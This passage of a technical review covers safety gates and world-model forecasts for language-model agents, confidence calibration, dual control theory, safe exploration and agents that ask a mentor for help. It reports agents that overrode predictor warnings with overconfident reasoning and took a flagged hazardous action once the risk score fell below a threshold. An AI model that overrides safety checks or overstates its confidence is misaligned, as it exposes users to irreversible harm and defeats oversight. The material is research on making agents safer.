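Optional forecasts did little because agents seldom used them well. On the digital tasks, agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe actions was 0% to 20%. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) also found that agents were reluctant to run simulations, especially larger and more capable models. Agents that did run one often looked at only one possible future or overrode the result with their own overconfident reasoning.

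Using a different model as the predictor didn't improve on self-checking either. With Qwen as the agent, digital safety rose by 3 to 4 points when the gate used Gemini or DeepSeek as the predictor, compared with 8 points when Qwen checked itself.

### Missed risks at short and long horizons

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models' forecasts separately from their decisions, using recorded runs. Given the situation at one step, a model had to judge whether the current action was risky and then whether each later action would be. These judgments extended to the sixth action in the digital tasks and the third in the household tasks.

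The models often had fairly high overall accuracy but missed many of the risky actions, which can easily happen when risk is rare. After the first action, several models caught a much smaller share of the risks and were much worse at naming the rule at stake, although some scores recovered later. Giving the predictor the full rules for the task could improve both abilities.

Part of the drop comes from the test itself. To judge the fourth action, the predictor has to predict the agent's earlier actions as well as their effects. A model that can predict the effects of any action could still fail by predicting the wrong actions. But a gate that looks several actions ahead has to make the same predictions, so the result is still evidence against relying on long forecasts.

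### Why altered forecasts kept the safety gain

In the last set of tests, the researchers altered the gate's feedback before it reached the agent. These are some of the results for Qwen on the digital tasks:

| Feedback | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text as the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgement reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
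| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent was slightly safer with an unrelated explanation than with the real one. The forecast could still have contributed to safety, because the swap kept the predictor's verdict on whether the action was risky, which the gate could use to block it. The real explanation seems to have helped the agent finish tasks, since completion fell by 10.5 points without it. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues removed SafePred's step-by-step explanations, compliance on tasks with delayed risks stayed at 100%, but the agent completed only 15.9% of them, compared with 22.7% with no check.

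Reversing the verdict produced the highest safety score in the table because most actions are safe, so a reversed gate blocks most of them, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. With Gemini as the agent, the reversed gate scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. Any check that blocks often will therefore score well on safety, whether or not its forecasts are right. Comparing the normal gate with one that blocked the same number of actions at random would have shown how much of the normal gate's gain comes from blocking the right ones.

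The pattern varied by agent. For Gemini, removing the explanation or replacing it with unrelated text lowered both safety and completion. Showing Gemini the real effect of each action in a sandbox raised its safety score to 82.4, ten points higher than with the normal forecast, but Qwen and GLM gained nothing. Better knowledge of consequences can make an agent safer, but not reliably. A sandbox tests one action at a time, so an agent can still combine harmless steps into a harmful result.

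One household run shows that an agent can correctly predict a hazard and still act unsafely. The agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked this and suggested switching off the strip first, but the simulator didn't allow that, and the agent proposed pouring again. The danger hadn't changed, and the predictor identified it again, but its output said careful pouring would manage it. It rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the action through and the run failed its safety check.

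### Plans that succeed only inside the model

Some consequences depend on what other people do, which a command's text doesn't reveal. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders in secret and then carry them out at the same time. The game has a rules engine, so the researchers could compare a language model's forecast with what would have happened.

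The researchers started from 500 board positions. An existing game-playing program chose the agent's orders for ten phases of play, while a language model predicted each new board from the agent's orders alone. A plan succeeded if the agent ended with at least as many supply centres, the territories that players compete for, as it began with. With GPT-6-Sol as the world model, 83.6% of the plans succeeded in its predictions, but 39.8% succeeded when the researchers replayed the same orders in the real game engine. When the same program played directly in the engine, it succeeded 65.0% of the time.

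The last comparison puts the replayed plans at a slight disadvantage, because their orders were fixed in advance and couldn't be adjusted to the real board. An agent that replanned after every move would lose less. Even so, the forecast was 44 percentage points too high for the plans as written.

The model's predictions were too optimistic mainly because of how it imagined the other players' moves. When the researchers also gave GPT-6-Sol the other players' orders, which no real player would have, plans succeeded 41.0% of the time in the model's predictions and 41.4% in the game engine. More training improved predictions of how the rules would resolve a set of orders, but not predictions of what the other players would do. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 320,000 moves predicted the whole next board correctly 93.8% of the time when given everyone's orders, and 24.4% when given only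 the agent's.

The selection effect can't explain these results, because the program here didn't search for plans that looked good. The effect did appear in a separate test, where the agent chose the best-looking of up to 32 candidate moves. As the number of candidates grew, the predicted gain rose but the real gain did not.

Comparing two actions is also unreliable if the model assumes different opponent moves for each. When changing the agent's orders made no difference to the next board, models given only the agent's orders still predicted a difference 40% to 60% of the time. A safety check that ranks candidate actions could therefore favor one because of a difference that would not occur. Diplomacy is an extreme case because the other players are opponents, but the results of editing a shared file or changing a price also depend on what others do next.

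### Stated confidence

An agent could discount a doubtful forecast if the language model reported its confidence accurately. Most measurements so far are of confidence that a whole task will succeed, and they show large overconfidence. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks reported an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still about twice the success rate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tried three ways of prompting for confidence, and all three overestimated the success rate. The paper suggests that an agent that has already chosen an action tends to justify it.

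The confidence figures can still be useful for ranking, because lower confidence tends to go with failure. A developer could use them to decide which actions to check more closely, or when to pause and ask a person, as long as nobody reads "90%" as a 10% chance of harm.

Training helps somewhat. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents for stating confidence that matched the outcome, which produced a usable early warning in text-based games without reducing success. But the agents mostly got better at recognising which tasks were hard, not which attempts at the same task would fail. That is a serious limit for the delete command, because clearing out build files is an easy task that nearly always works and is dangerous only on the one attempt where the variable is unset.

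Ni and colleagues came closer to measuring confidence about consequences by asking models for the probability that a price on the betting market Polymarket would stay the same. Prompted models gave probabilities that were too high, and the error grew as they predicted further ahead. A small model trained on market records gave probabilities that matched the real frequencies at all three time spans tested. Good calibration is therefore possible when an agent has plenty of recorded outcomes of the same kind, but a developer is unlikely to have that many records of home directories being deleted.

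Another option is to ask for the forecast several times and measure how much the answers vary. In a small check by Ni and colleagues, GPT-6-Sol gave the same answer every time for only 3 of 17 repeated prompts, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so a single forecast can miss much of this variation. But repeated forecasts, like the networks in an ensemble, can agree and all be wrong, as they probably would be about the variable that the new shell has lost.

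## Dual control: acting so as to learn the model

An agent that doesn't know whether a variable is set can print it before running the delete command. A driver who doesn't know how slippery the road is can press the brakes while there is still plenty of room. Both actions are useful mainly for what they reveal. In 1960 and 1961, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that anyone controlling a poorly understood system has to steer it towards a goal and also disturb it enough to learn how it responds. He called this dual control. Pessimistic methods that learn from fixed data leave out this kind of learning.

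### When an action changes what the agent will know

An action has a dual effect if it changes both the state and how uncertain the agent will be afterwards. Bar-Shalom and Tse defined this formally in 1974, as Corva (2026) explains in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*. Their definition uses the covariance of the error in the agent's estimate of the state, given everything it has observed. (A covariance is a variance for several quantities at once.) If this covariance doesn't depend on the agent's past actions, those actions have no dual effect of this kind.

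In Corva's example, an agent makes one move and then takes one noisy reading of its position. Before the reading, the variance of its position is 2, whichever move it makes. If the sensor's noise variance is always 1, the reading reduces the variance to 0.67 wherever the agent goes. If the noise variance is instead 1 + x², the sensor works best near zero. Staying at zero still gives 0.67. Moving to x = 2 raises the noise variance to 5 and leaves a variance of 1.43, so the reading at zero carries about three times as much information.

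Engineers can use this distinction to judge when certainty equivalence is safe. Suppose the system is linear and the agent aims to minimize the sum of squared distances from the target and squared control efforts. If its actions have no dual effect, the agent loses nothing by treating its best estimate of the state as the truth. Engineers can then design the estimator and the controller independently.

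Bar-Shalom and Tse also argued the converse, that certainty equivalence is optimal only when there is no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel later found an error in that proof and gave a counterexample. A dual effect therefore makes learning through action possible, but doesn't guarantee that it is worthwhile. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026) separates the two issues by splitting the expected future cost into a part that has no dual effect and a part that contains the whole incentive to explore.

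### Caution and probing in one equation

An unknown number in the model usually creates a dual effect. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a system that has a single number as its state. A simple case is

x′ = x + bu + noise

The agent sees x exactly, chooses a push u, and wants to bring x′ to zero. It doesn't know b, the strength of its push. Its belief about b is a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 4, so it isn't sure which way a push will move the state. The noise has variance 1, and the state starts at x = 1.

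Certainty equivalence takes b to be 1 and gives u = −1, which would land exactly on zero if the noise were zero and the estimate were right. A cautious agent also counts the spread in b. For any push, the expected squared distance from zero is

(1 + u)² + 4u² + 1

The first term is the square of the average miss, the second comes from the uncertainty about b, and the last is the noise. The total is smallest at u = −0.2, where it is 1.8. At u = −1 it is 5, which is worse than the total of 2 from doing nothing.

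The agent learns much less from the small push. Each push u raises the precision of the estimate of b (1 divided by the variance) by u² divided by the noise variance. The precision therefore rises from 0.25 to 1.25 after the push of −1, but only to 0.29 after the push of −0.2. In the cautious case, the variance falls from 4 to about 3.4. If the mean and the state are both still 1, the next cautious push will be about −0.22, only slightly larger than the last.

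Greater uncertainty makes this worse. With a variance of 99, the cautious push is −0.01 and the precision rises by about 1%. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon. The agent acts weakly because it is uncertain, so it learns little and stays uncertain. As the variance grows, both the push and the learning shrink towards zero, however far the state is from its target.

In this system, the noise eventually ends the stalemate because it moves the state at random, and the agent pushes harder when the state is farther from its target. With a variance of 99, the precision takes about 14 steps on average to double. By then the state is typically almost 4 units from the target, so the agent learns only after control has failed.

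Péron, Baker and colleagues (2020), in *A Continuous Time Formulation of Stochastic Dual Control*, study an agent that knows the strength of its push, u, but not the direction, and initially gives each direction 50% probability. Evidence for the correct direction builds up in proportion to u², so a push half as strong takes four times as long to reach the same confidence. At the paper's noise level, the agent needs on average about 6 units of time to reach 95% confidence at u = 0.5, and about 147 at u = 0.1.

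### Planning over beliefs

In principle, an agent can find the right balance by treating its own belief as part of the state. Write β for the belief about b, which here consists of a mean and a precision. Write β′ for the belief after the agent has seen x′ and applied Bayes' rule. The lowest expected cost from step k onwards then satisfies a Bellman equation:

V_k(x, β) = min over u of E[ x′² + V_{k+1}(x′, β′) ]

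The expectation is over both the noise and the unknown b. Since the future cost depends on β′, it already includes the benefit to later control when an action makes the belief more precise, so the objective needs no weight for curiosity.

The cautious rule is exactly right on the last step, when the agent can no longer use what it learns, but it is too cautious with two steps to go. The table compares three first pushes in the example, each followed by the best second push.

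| Rule for the first push | Push | Precision afterwards | Expected squared distance after step 1 | After step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −1 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 1.96 | 6.96 |
| One-step caution | −0.2 | 0.29 | 1.80 | 2.58 | 4.38 |
| Two-step planning | about −0.33 | 0.36 | 1.88 | 2.40 | 4.28 |

The two-step planner trades a slightly worse first result for a better second one. The gain is only about 2% here because the agent can use what it learns just once. An agent using certainty equivalence learns the most, but it loses far more in doing so than it gains from what it learns.

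Even this small problem needs numerical integration, because the best second push is a ratio involving the first push, the noise and the true b, and its expected cost has no exact formula. Each further step adds another layer of integration. Storing the answer in a table doesn't scale either. A bell-curve belief about ten unknown numbers has 10 means and 55 variances and covariances, so a grid with ten values for each would have 10⁶⁵ cells, and a neural network has millions of unknown numbers. Péron and colleagues note that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

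### Adding excitation

The approximation that needs the least computation keeps certainty equivalence and adds random noise to the agent's actions. Lu and Mo (2023), in *Almost Surely √T Regret Bound for Adaptive LQR*, analyse this for linear systems whose equations the agent must learn. At step k, they add noise of size k^(−1/4), which falls to half its original size by step 16 and a tenth by step 10,000.

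This rate balances two losses. The loss from the added noise grows with the square of the noise, k^(−1/2), which adds up to about 2√T over T steps. The information from the noise also adds up to about √T, so the squared error in the model shrinks like 1/√T. That error causes a similar loss at every step, which again totals about √T. If the noise faded faster, the model would improve too slowly, and if it faded more slowly, the noise itself would cause too much loss. Lu and Mo prove that, with probability one, the total extra loss compared with an agent that knows the system grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

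Lu and Mo's controller also has a "circuit breaker". If the learned controller calls for an unusually large push, the agent treats this as a sign that its model may have made the system unstable, and it switches to a fallback for a while. This relies on the assumption that the system is stable if left alone, or that the designers already know a controller that stabilises it. Without that assumption, the agent would have no safe fallback while it learned.

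The noise can also fade according to how much the agent has learned, rather than how much time has passed. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (Oveissi and Goel, 2026) explains why reducing the noise as the model's predictions improve doesn't work. A small prediction error doesn't show that the model is right. For example, an agent that always fires two thrusters equally can learn their combined force and predict every result perfectly without knowing how strong either one is, then mispredict its first turn.

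Oveissi and Goel instead tie the noise to the largest remaining variance p in the agent's estimates:

noise size = starting size × (p / starting p)^β

Here β is a number between 0 and 1, so the noise fades more slowly than the uncertainty. With β = 0.5, for example, the noise falls to a tenth of its starting size when p falls to a hundredth. For stable linear systems with exact measurements, the researchers prove that both the noise and the uncertainty reach zero while the estimates converge to the true values. In one simulation of a system with six unknown numbers, the normal input was too simple to identify all six, and the estimates stayed wrong. They converged once the researchers added noise, whether constant or fading.

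Random noise is unrelated to what the agent needs to know or when a disturbance would be harmful. It is as likely to make a car press the brakes in front of a lorry as in light traffic.

### Bonuses and limited look-ahead

The agent can direct its probing by adding an information bonus to each plan's score. The bonus is a reward for the uncertainty the plan would remove, multiplied by a weight the designer chooses. This usually takes far less computation than planning over beliefs, but the bonus rewards all knowledge equally, including knowledge that will never affect a decision.

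Klenske and Hennig compared a bonus with an approximation to full dual control that Tse and Bar-Shalom developed in 1973. It works in three stages:

1. Plan a path by certainty equivalence.
2. Around that path, estimate how much the remaining uncertainty will cost, allowing for how future observations will reduce it.
3. Repeat both calculations for many possible current actions, and choose the one with the lowest total.

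The agent therefore predicts what it will learn, but only near one planned path. Klenske and Hennig extended the method to nonlinear models, including a small neural network, and ran every controller 50 times on simulated carts moving over an uneven slope.

| Task | True model known | Certainty equivalence | With information bonus | Approximate dual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold still, then a free period, then precise moves | 1.75 | 2.49 | 2.64 | 1.96 |
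| One of two unknown slopes never matters | 7.15 | 15.72 | 20.88 | 14.33 |
| The agent assumes that the slopes may drift | 0.66 | 1.76 | 84.91 | 1.62 |

The figures are average costs, so lower is better. In the first task, errors were not penalized for about five steps in the middle. The dual controller held still until then, experimented vigorously, and was ready when errors were penalized again. The bonus controller experimented from the start, when errors were heavily penalized. The certainty-equivalence controller learned only by accident and began the precise moves with a poor model.

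In the last task, the agent believed that its knowledge would go out of date. The bonus controller kept leaving its target to refresh its knowledge of a slope it had already passed, while the dual controller let that knowledge go out of date. The bonus used one fixed weight in each task, so a better weight might have narrowed the gap between the two controllers. Dual control's advantage over plain certainty equivalence was 21% in the first task but only 8% to 9% in the other two. All the systems were very simple. Dual control also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to redo the first two stages for every action it considers.

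Péron and colleagues simplify the problem differently, by replacing the random future with its average course, including the average change in the agent's belief. They then solve the resulting problem with standard tools. The agent follows the solution briefly, observes what happens and plans again. Their results suggest that this works about as well as exact planning on small problems and stays practical when there are several states to control.

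None of these methods identifies which experiments are too dangerous to try. In the example, a push of −0.33 is worthwhile on average, but if b is −3, it moves the state from 1 to about 2, away from the target. Under the cost formula, this is a modest loss, but if the state were a car's position between two walls, the same move might cause a crash.

### Probing with a verified way out

*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats whether an experiment is safe and whether it is worthwhile as separate questions. Its method, Dual-gatekeeper, lets a robot experiment only when it has a checked plan for getting back to safety.

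The robot keeps a range of possible values for each unknown constant in its equations. Outside disturbances have a known limit, so each measurement rules out any value that would require a larger disturbance to explain it. Suppose full braking slows a car by somewhere between 2 and 8 m/s², and wind and slope change that by at most 0.5 m/s². If the car brakes and measures 7.6 m/s², the true value must lie between 7.1 and 8.

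Each time it plans, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It plans the best route for its task, using the middle of each range.
2. It generates pairs of plans of several lengths. One plan in each pair makes an informative manoeuvre and then returns to a backup, and the other follows the backup throughout.
3. It discards a pair unless both plans pass the safety check.
4. It compares the predicted costs of the two plans. The difference is the price of the experiment, and the robot discards the pair if that price exceeds what remains of a fixed exploration budget.
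5. It chooses the manoeuvre expected to narrow the ranges most, with a preference for quick results. If no manoeuvre qualifies, it follows a checked backup, and if it has no new one, it continues with the last plan that passed.

In the braking example, a car travelling at 10 m/s tests its brakes for half a second. In the worst case, full braking slows it by only 1.5 m/s², because the road allows 2 m/s² and wind and slope take away 0.5. If the car starts the test 40 m from the obstacle, it ends at 9.25 m/s with about 35.2 m left and needs about 28.5 m to stop, so the test passes the safety check. If it starts at 30 m, only about 25.2 m remain, so the test fails the check. At 30 m, braking without a test would also end in a crash in the worst case, which is why the method requires the robot to have a safe backup at all times.

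In the first set of simulations, a quadrotor drone flew through three obstacle courses with unknown air drag. The safety check covered every possible drag value and every allowed disturbance. In the second set, a racing car had to learn its tyres' grip. The car tested each plan in 1,000 simulated runs with random grip and disturbances, and its fallback was to follow the centre of the track slowly.

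| Method | Drone arrival times on the three courses | Racing lap |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 18.7 s, 16.0 s, 15.9 s | 244.9 s |
| Learning only from normal driving or flying | 10.8 s, 11.8 s, 11.7 s | 77.1 s |
| Information bonus | 14.0 s, 12.0 s, 11.9 s | 77.9 s |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 10.0 s, 11.6 s, 11.5 s | 76.4 s |

Dual-gatekeeper was the fastest every time, but most of the improvement came from measurements taken during ordinary flying and driving, which already narrowed the ranges by at least 98%. Deliberate experiments saved a further 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for the drone and 0.7 seconds for the car, so these tests show more clearly that safe probing is possible than that it is necessary. In the racing test, the robot used less than a tenth of its exploration budget.

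The racing car spent 10.5 seconds of its lap on informative driving under Dual-gatekeeper, and between 71 and 76 seconds under the bonus at any of the three positive weights tested. With the largest weight, the car learned its grip most precisely but took 81.6 seconds to finish the lap, over four seconds longer than the car that never experimented deliberately. If a designer sets the weight too high, the robot keeps testing what it has already learned.

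### What the guarantee assumes

Naveed and colleagues prove that the drone never leaves the safe region and that the predicted cost of its experiments stays within the budget. They assume that the equations of motion are right except for a few constants, whose true values lie inside the initial ranges and stay fixed during the mission. They also assume that disturbances stay below a known limit, that the drone observes its state exactly, and that it has a feasible backup every time it replans.

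Requiring the constants to stay fixed is a serious restriction on a road. The ranges can only shrink, so once a good stop has ruled out values below 7.1 m/s², the car can't restore them. If it then drives onto ice, the true value lies outside the range, and every plan that passes the check is based on more grip than the car has. The next hard braking would show that the range is wrong, but by then the car would already be relying on it. An image-based world model has no such list of constants, so it is even further from meeting the conditions.

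The budget limits the predicted cost, and the real cost can be higher if the prediction is wrong. Naveed and colleagues say that limiting the real cost would take further assumptions.

The racing version gives a weaker guarantee. It allows a chosen chance of failure, covers one round of planning rather than a whole lap, and checks safety only at the simulation's time steps. The researchers tried three tolerances on a road whose grip was at the bottom of the initial range. After 0.3 seconds, the car had narrowed its estimate of the friction coefficient to between 0.45 and 0.58. The true value was 0.45.

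| Allowed chance of failure | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs of the chosen plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | No violation in eight seconds |
| 5% | 22 | Exceeded the tyre-force limit |
| 10% | 66 | Exceeded the tyre-force limit |

Naveed and colleagues note that the violations are consistent with a failure rate above zero, but there may be a more specific reason. The simulated runs drew grip values evenly from the whole range, so a 2% failure rate is an average over roads. If all 22 failures came from the slipperiest values, the plan would fail every time on this road and never fail on nearly all the others. The check's mistake would then be averaging over hypotheses, as in the folder-deletion example. The drone's check avoids this by requiring safety for every value in the range.

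### When a probe costs more than it returns

Probing isn't always part of the best policy, even for an agent that knows very little. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, proves this for the system

x′ = ax + u + w

The unknown number a is fixed and lies between −Δ and Δ. The disturbance w can take any value between −1 and 1 at each step, and the state x starts at zero. The agent wants to minimize the largest distance from zero that x ever reaches, assuming the worst possible a and disturbances.

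Ho shows that the best possible worst case is exactly 1 + Δ. The agent achieves it without ever making a push in order to learn. It tracks the range of values of a that fit everything it has seen, and acts as if the middle of that range were the true value.

Suppose Δ = 5. The worst case begins with a disturbance that moves the state from 0 to 1. The agent learns nothing about a from this, because a was multiplied by zero. The middle of the range is still 0, so the agent doesn't push. If a is 5 and the next disturbance is 1, the state jumps to 5 × 1 + 1 = 6. Only a = 5 could have produced that jump, so the agent now knows a. From then on, it can cancel the system's own motion and keep the state within 1 of zero.

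Now suppose the agent starts with a probe of 0.5. The disturbance adds 1, so the state reaches 1.5, again without revealing anything about a. At the next step it reaches 5 × 1.5 + 1 = 8.5. The system has multiplied the probe by 5 before the agent could use any information from it. In general, an initial probe of size η incurs a penalty of at least ηΔ.

Ho also works out lower limits for several other common strategies:

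| Strategy | Worst distance from zero when Δ = 5 |
|---|---|
| Act on the middle of the range, no probe | 6 |
| The same, after a first probe of 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Experiment for a while, then stop updating the model | At least 11 |
| The same, with pushes at rest no larger than 1 | No limit |
| Always act on one end of the range | At least 19 |

Small experiments fail completely in the fourth row because the disturbance can cancel each push exactly. The state then never moves, the agent learns nothing, and it settles on a model that may be badly wrong.

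### Averages, totals and peaks

Ho's result is consistent with the two-step example because the agents have different aims. The agent in the example averages over the values of b it considers possible and adds up its losses over time, so a small loss now is worthwhile if it reduces later losses by more. Ho's agent assumes the worst values and counts only the largest excursion, so lower losses later can't make up for a large excursion that has already happened.

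Whether the best policy includes probing depends on how losses are counted over time, as well as on the worst-case assumption. Ho points out that the best worst-case policies can include probing when the cost is a sum of squares over time, even in systems where the agent has full control.

The policy with the lowest peak can perform poorly by other measures. With Δ = 5, suppose a is 1 and a single small disturbance moves the state to 1/6. The agent doesn't push, so the state stays at 1/6 forever. Such a small state is consistent with every value of a in the range, so the agent never learns a. This closely resembles the turn-off phenomenon. It doesn't raise the peak, but after 1,000 steps the agent has accumulated a total distance of about 167, while an agent that knew a would have corrected the error after one step.

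A controller can also look excellent on average while exceeding a set limit by unbounded amounts. Ho describes one that adds rare but ever larger probes at steps whose spacing keeps doubling. The number of times it exceeds the limit grows only with the logarithm of time, but there is no bound on how far it goes. A low total extra cost, such as Lu and Mo prove, therefore does not by itself show that an agent is safe at every step.

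A safety check usually has a fixed limit, such as the position of a wall. If the wall in Ho's example is at 7, an agent that doesn't probe can never hit it, but a probe of 0.5 could lead to a crash. If the wall is at 9, probing and not probing are both safe, and the agent can decide whether to probe by weighing the average cost against the benefit. Dual-gatekeeper also treats safety and cost separately for the drone, using the worst case to decide which experiments are allowed and predicted cost to decide which have an acceptable cost.

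Ho's agent also has two advantages over the car on the doubtful road. It knows exactly what its own push will do, and any disturbance large enough to be dangerous also reveals a. The car is unsure about the effect of its own brakes and learns nothing about them until it uses them.

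## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

When an experiment could do permanent harm, an agent needs another source of information, such as a mentor who already knows what to do. Testing a car's brakes on an empty road takes only a little time, but an agent that deletes a folder to find out whether anyone needs it gets the answer after the folder is gone.

### Why trial and error fails

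*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the problem with two possible worlds. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a trap, Kosoy's term for a state the agent can never leave, where it gets no reward. In the other, the effects of a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can only guess, and it can't learn from a wrong guess because it never gets another chance.

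Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some proofs require that the agent can recover from any state, or that someone resets it after each attempt. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from its present state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that an agent stuck in a trap, a bad state it cannot escape, performs perfectly by that standard, because no action there could earn more reward. Kosoy adds that algorithms with general guarantees of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter.

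A mentor can steer the agent away from b before the agent ever tries it. An agent that always asks is as safe as its mentor but saves the mentor no work, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask.

### The reject option

The simplest such rule is the reject option. C. K. Chow worked it out in 1957, and developed it further in 1970, for machines that read printed characters and could pass a doubtful one to a person. The machine hands over a case when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of asking. If p is the chance of an error, C is its cost and c is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

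p × C > c

Suppose answering the agent's question takes $2 worth of a person's time and losing some files would cost $1,000. The agent should then ask whenever the chance of losing the files is above 0.2%. There is a 2% chance that the variable in the delete command is unset, so the expected loss is $20 and the agent should ask.

The rule depends on an accurate p. If the predictor wrongly estimates the chance at 0.01%, the agent calculates an expected loss of 10 cents and doesn't ask. The rule also treats each case separately, so it doesn't account for what the agent could learn from the answer or limit the total risk across cases.

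### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make the total risk the agent's objective. At each step t, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what to do. The payoff μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, provided none has happened already. The chance of getting through all T steps is therefore the product

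μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's regret is the product of the mentor's payoffs minus the product of its own. Ordinary learning theory lets total regret grow as long as the average per step shrinks, but Plaut and colleagues require total regret to approach zero as runs get longer. The agent never observes its payoffs, since in real life it can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

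To learn from a mentor's answer, the agent has to apply it to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that the advice carries over to similar situations, which they call local generalization. If the agent is in situation x and uses the mentor's action for an earlier situation x′ instead of the mentor's action for x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant the agent doesn't need to know. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.01, the old advice adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

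This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value. This means that in the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the situations, here the numbers from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk. Which one is safe varies independently from section to section, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others. The risk of the wrong action is highest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at the edges, as local generalization requires.

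For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections, L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections contain no question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, but the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%.

The mentor in this proof follows a rule with a separate, arbitrary answer for every section. Many real rules are simpler, such as "brake if the obstacle is nearer than a certain distance", which has one unknown number. Learning theorists measure this simplicity with the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which a class of rules can produce every combination of answers. The braking rule has a VC dimension of 1, because no rule of this form brakes at 40 m but not at 20 m. The VC dimension of the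 rules in the proof equals the number of sections.

Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can succeed if it knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class has a finite VC dimension. The situations must also not be too concentrated on a few exact cases. (An alternative version of the theorem allows any sequence of situations but uses a stricter measure of simplicity, the Littlestone dimension.) Their algorithm works as follows:

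1. Give a weight to each policy the mentor might be following.
2. On a small, random share of steps, ask the mentor, and lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. On the other steps, pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight, and take its action as a proposal.
4. Before acting, find the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor recommended the same action. If it is too different from the present one, ask.

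The weights limit how many wrong proposals the agent makes, and the similarity test limits the harm from each. If the agent makes five wrong proposals and each adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk, the total added risk is at most 0.5 percentage points.

As the run length T grows, both the regret and the share of steps with a question approach zero. The designers set the similarity threshold based on the planned length of the run. When a single number describes the situation, the threshold is 0.01 for 1,000 steps and 0.0001 for a million, so an agent with a longer run ahead has to be more cautious from the start.

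### Earning reward as well as staying safe

An agent could avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing useful, so Plaut and colleagues add a reward to the problem in the 2025 paper. The agent's actions now determine which situations it meets later, some of their effects are permanent, and nobody resets the agent. Regret compares the total reward on the agent's path with the total on the path the mentor would have taken. An agent that enters a trap at the first step therefore loses out on reward at every later step.

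The algorithm stays much the same, because an agent that is safe enough gets nearly as much reward as its mentor. The agent never sees the payoffs, so its safety guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including those under which it is catastrophic to reach states the mentor rarely reaches. The agent must therefore visit nearly the same states as the mentor, and it usually takes the same actions there. Plaut and colleagues prove that the reward lost over T steps is at most T + 1 times the safety regret. Since the safety regret approaches zero as T grows, the average loss per step does too.

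Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which they liken to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs. It also learns very slowly when many numbers describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe a situation. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when n = 1, but about four million times as many when n = 10. They suggest starting from recorded data, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space of situations one question at a time.

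### The pessimistic agent

An agent can also use a posterior over world models to decide when to ask for help, which doesn't require a measure of similarity. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that keeps its most probable world models, adding them in order of probability until their total exceeds a chosen level β. This selection rule is close to the plausible-set rule for bounding harm. The agent then plans for the best worst-case reward among these models.

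The agent gave 90% probability to "nobody needs the old folder", 9% to "other programs use it" and 1% to "it holds the only copy of customer records". Suppose deleting the folder is worth 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 in the three cases, and leaving it alone is always worth 0.6. With β = 0.85, the agent keeps only the first hypothesis and deletes the folder. With β = 0.95, it also keeps the second, so deletion is worth 0.4 in the worst case and the agent leaves the folder alone.

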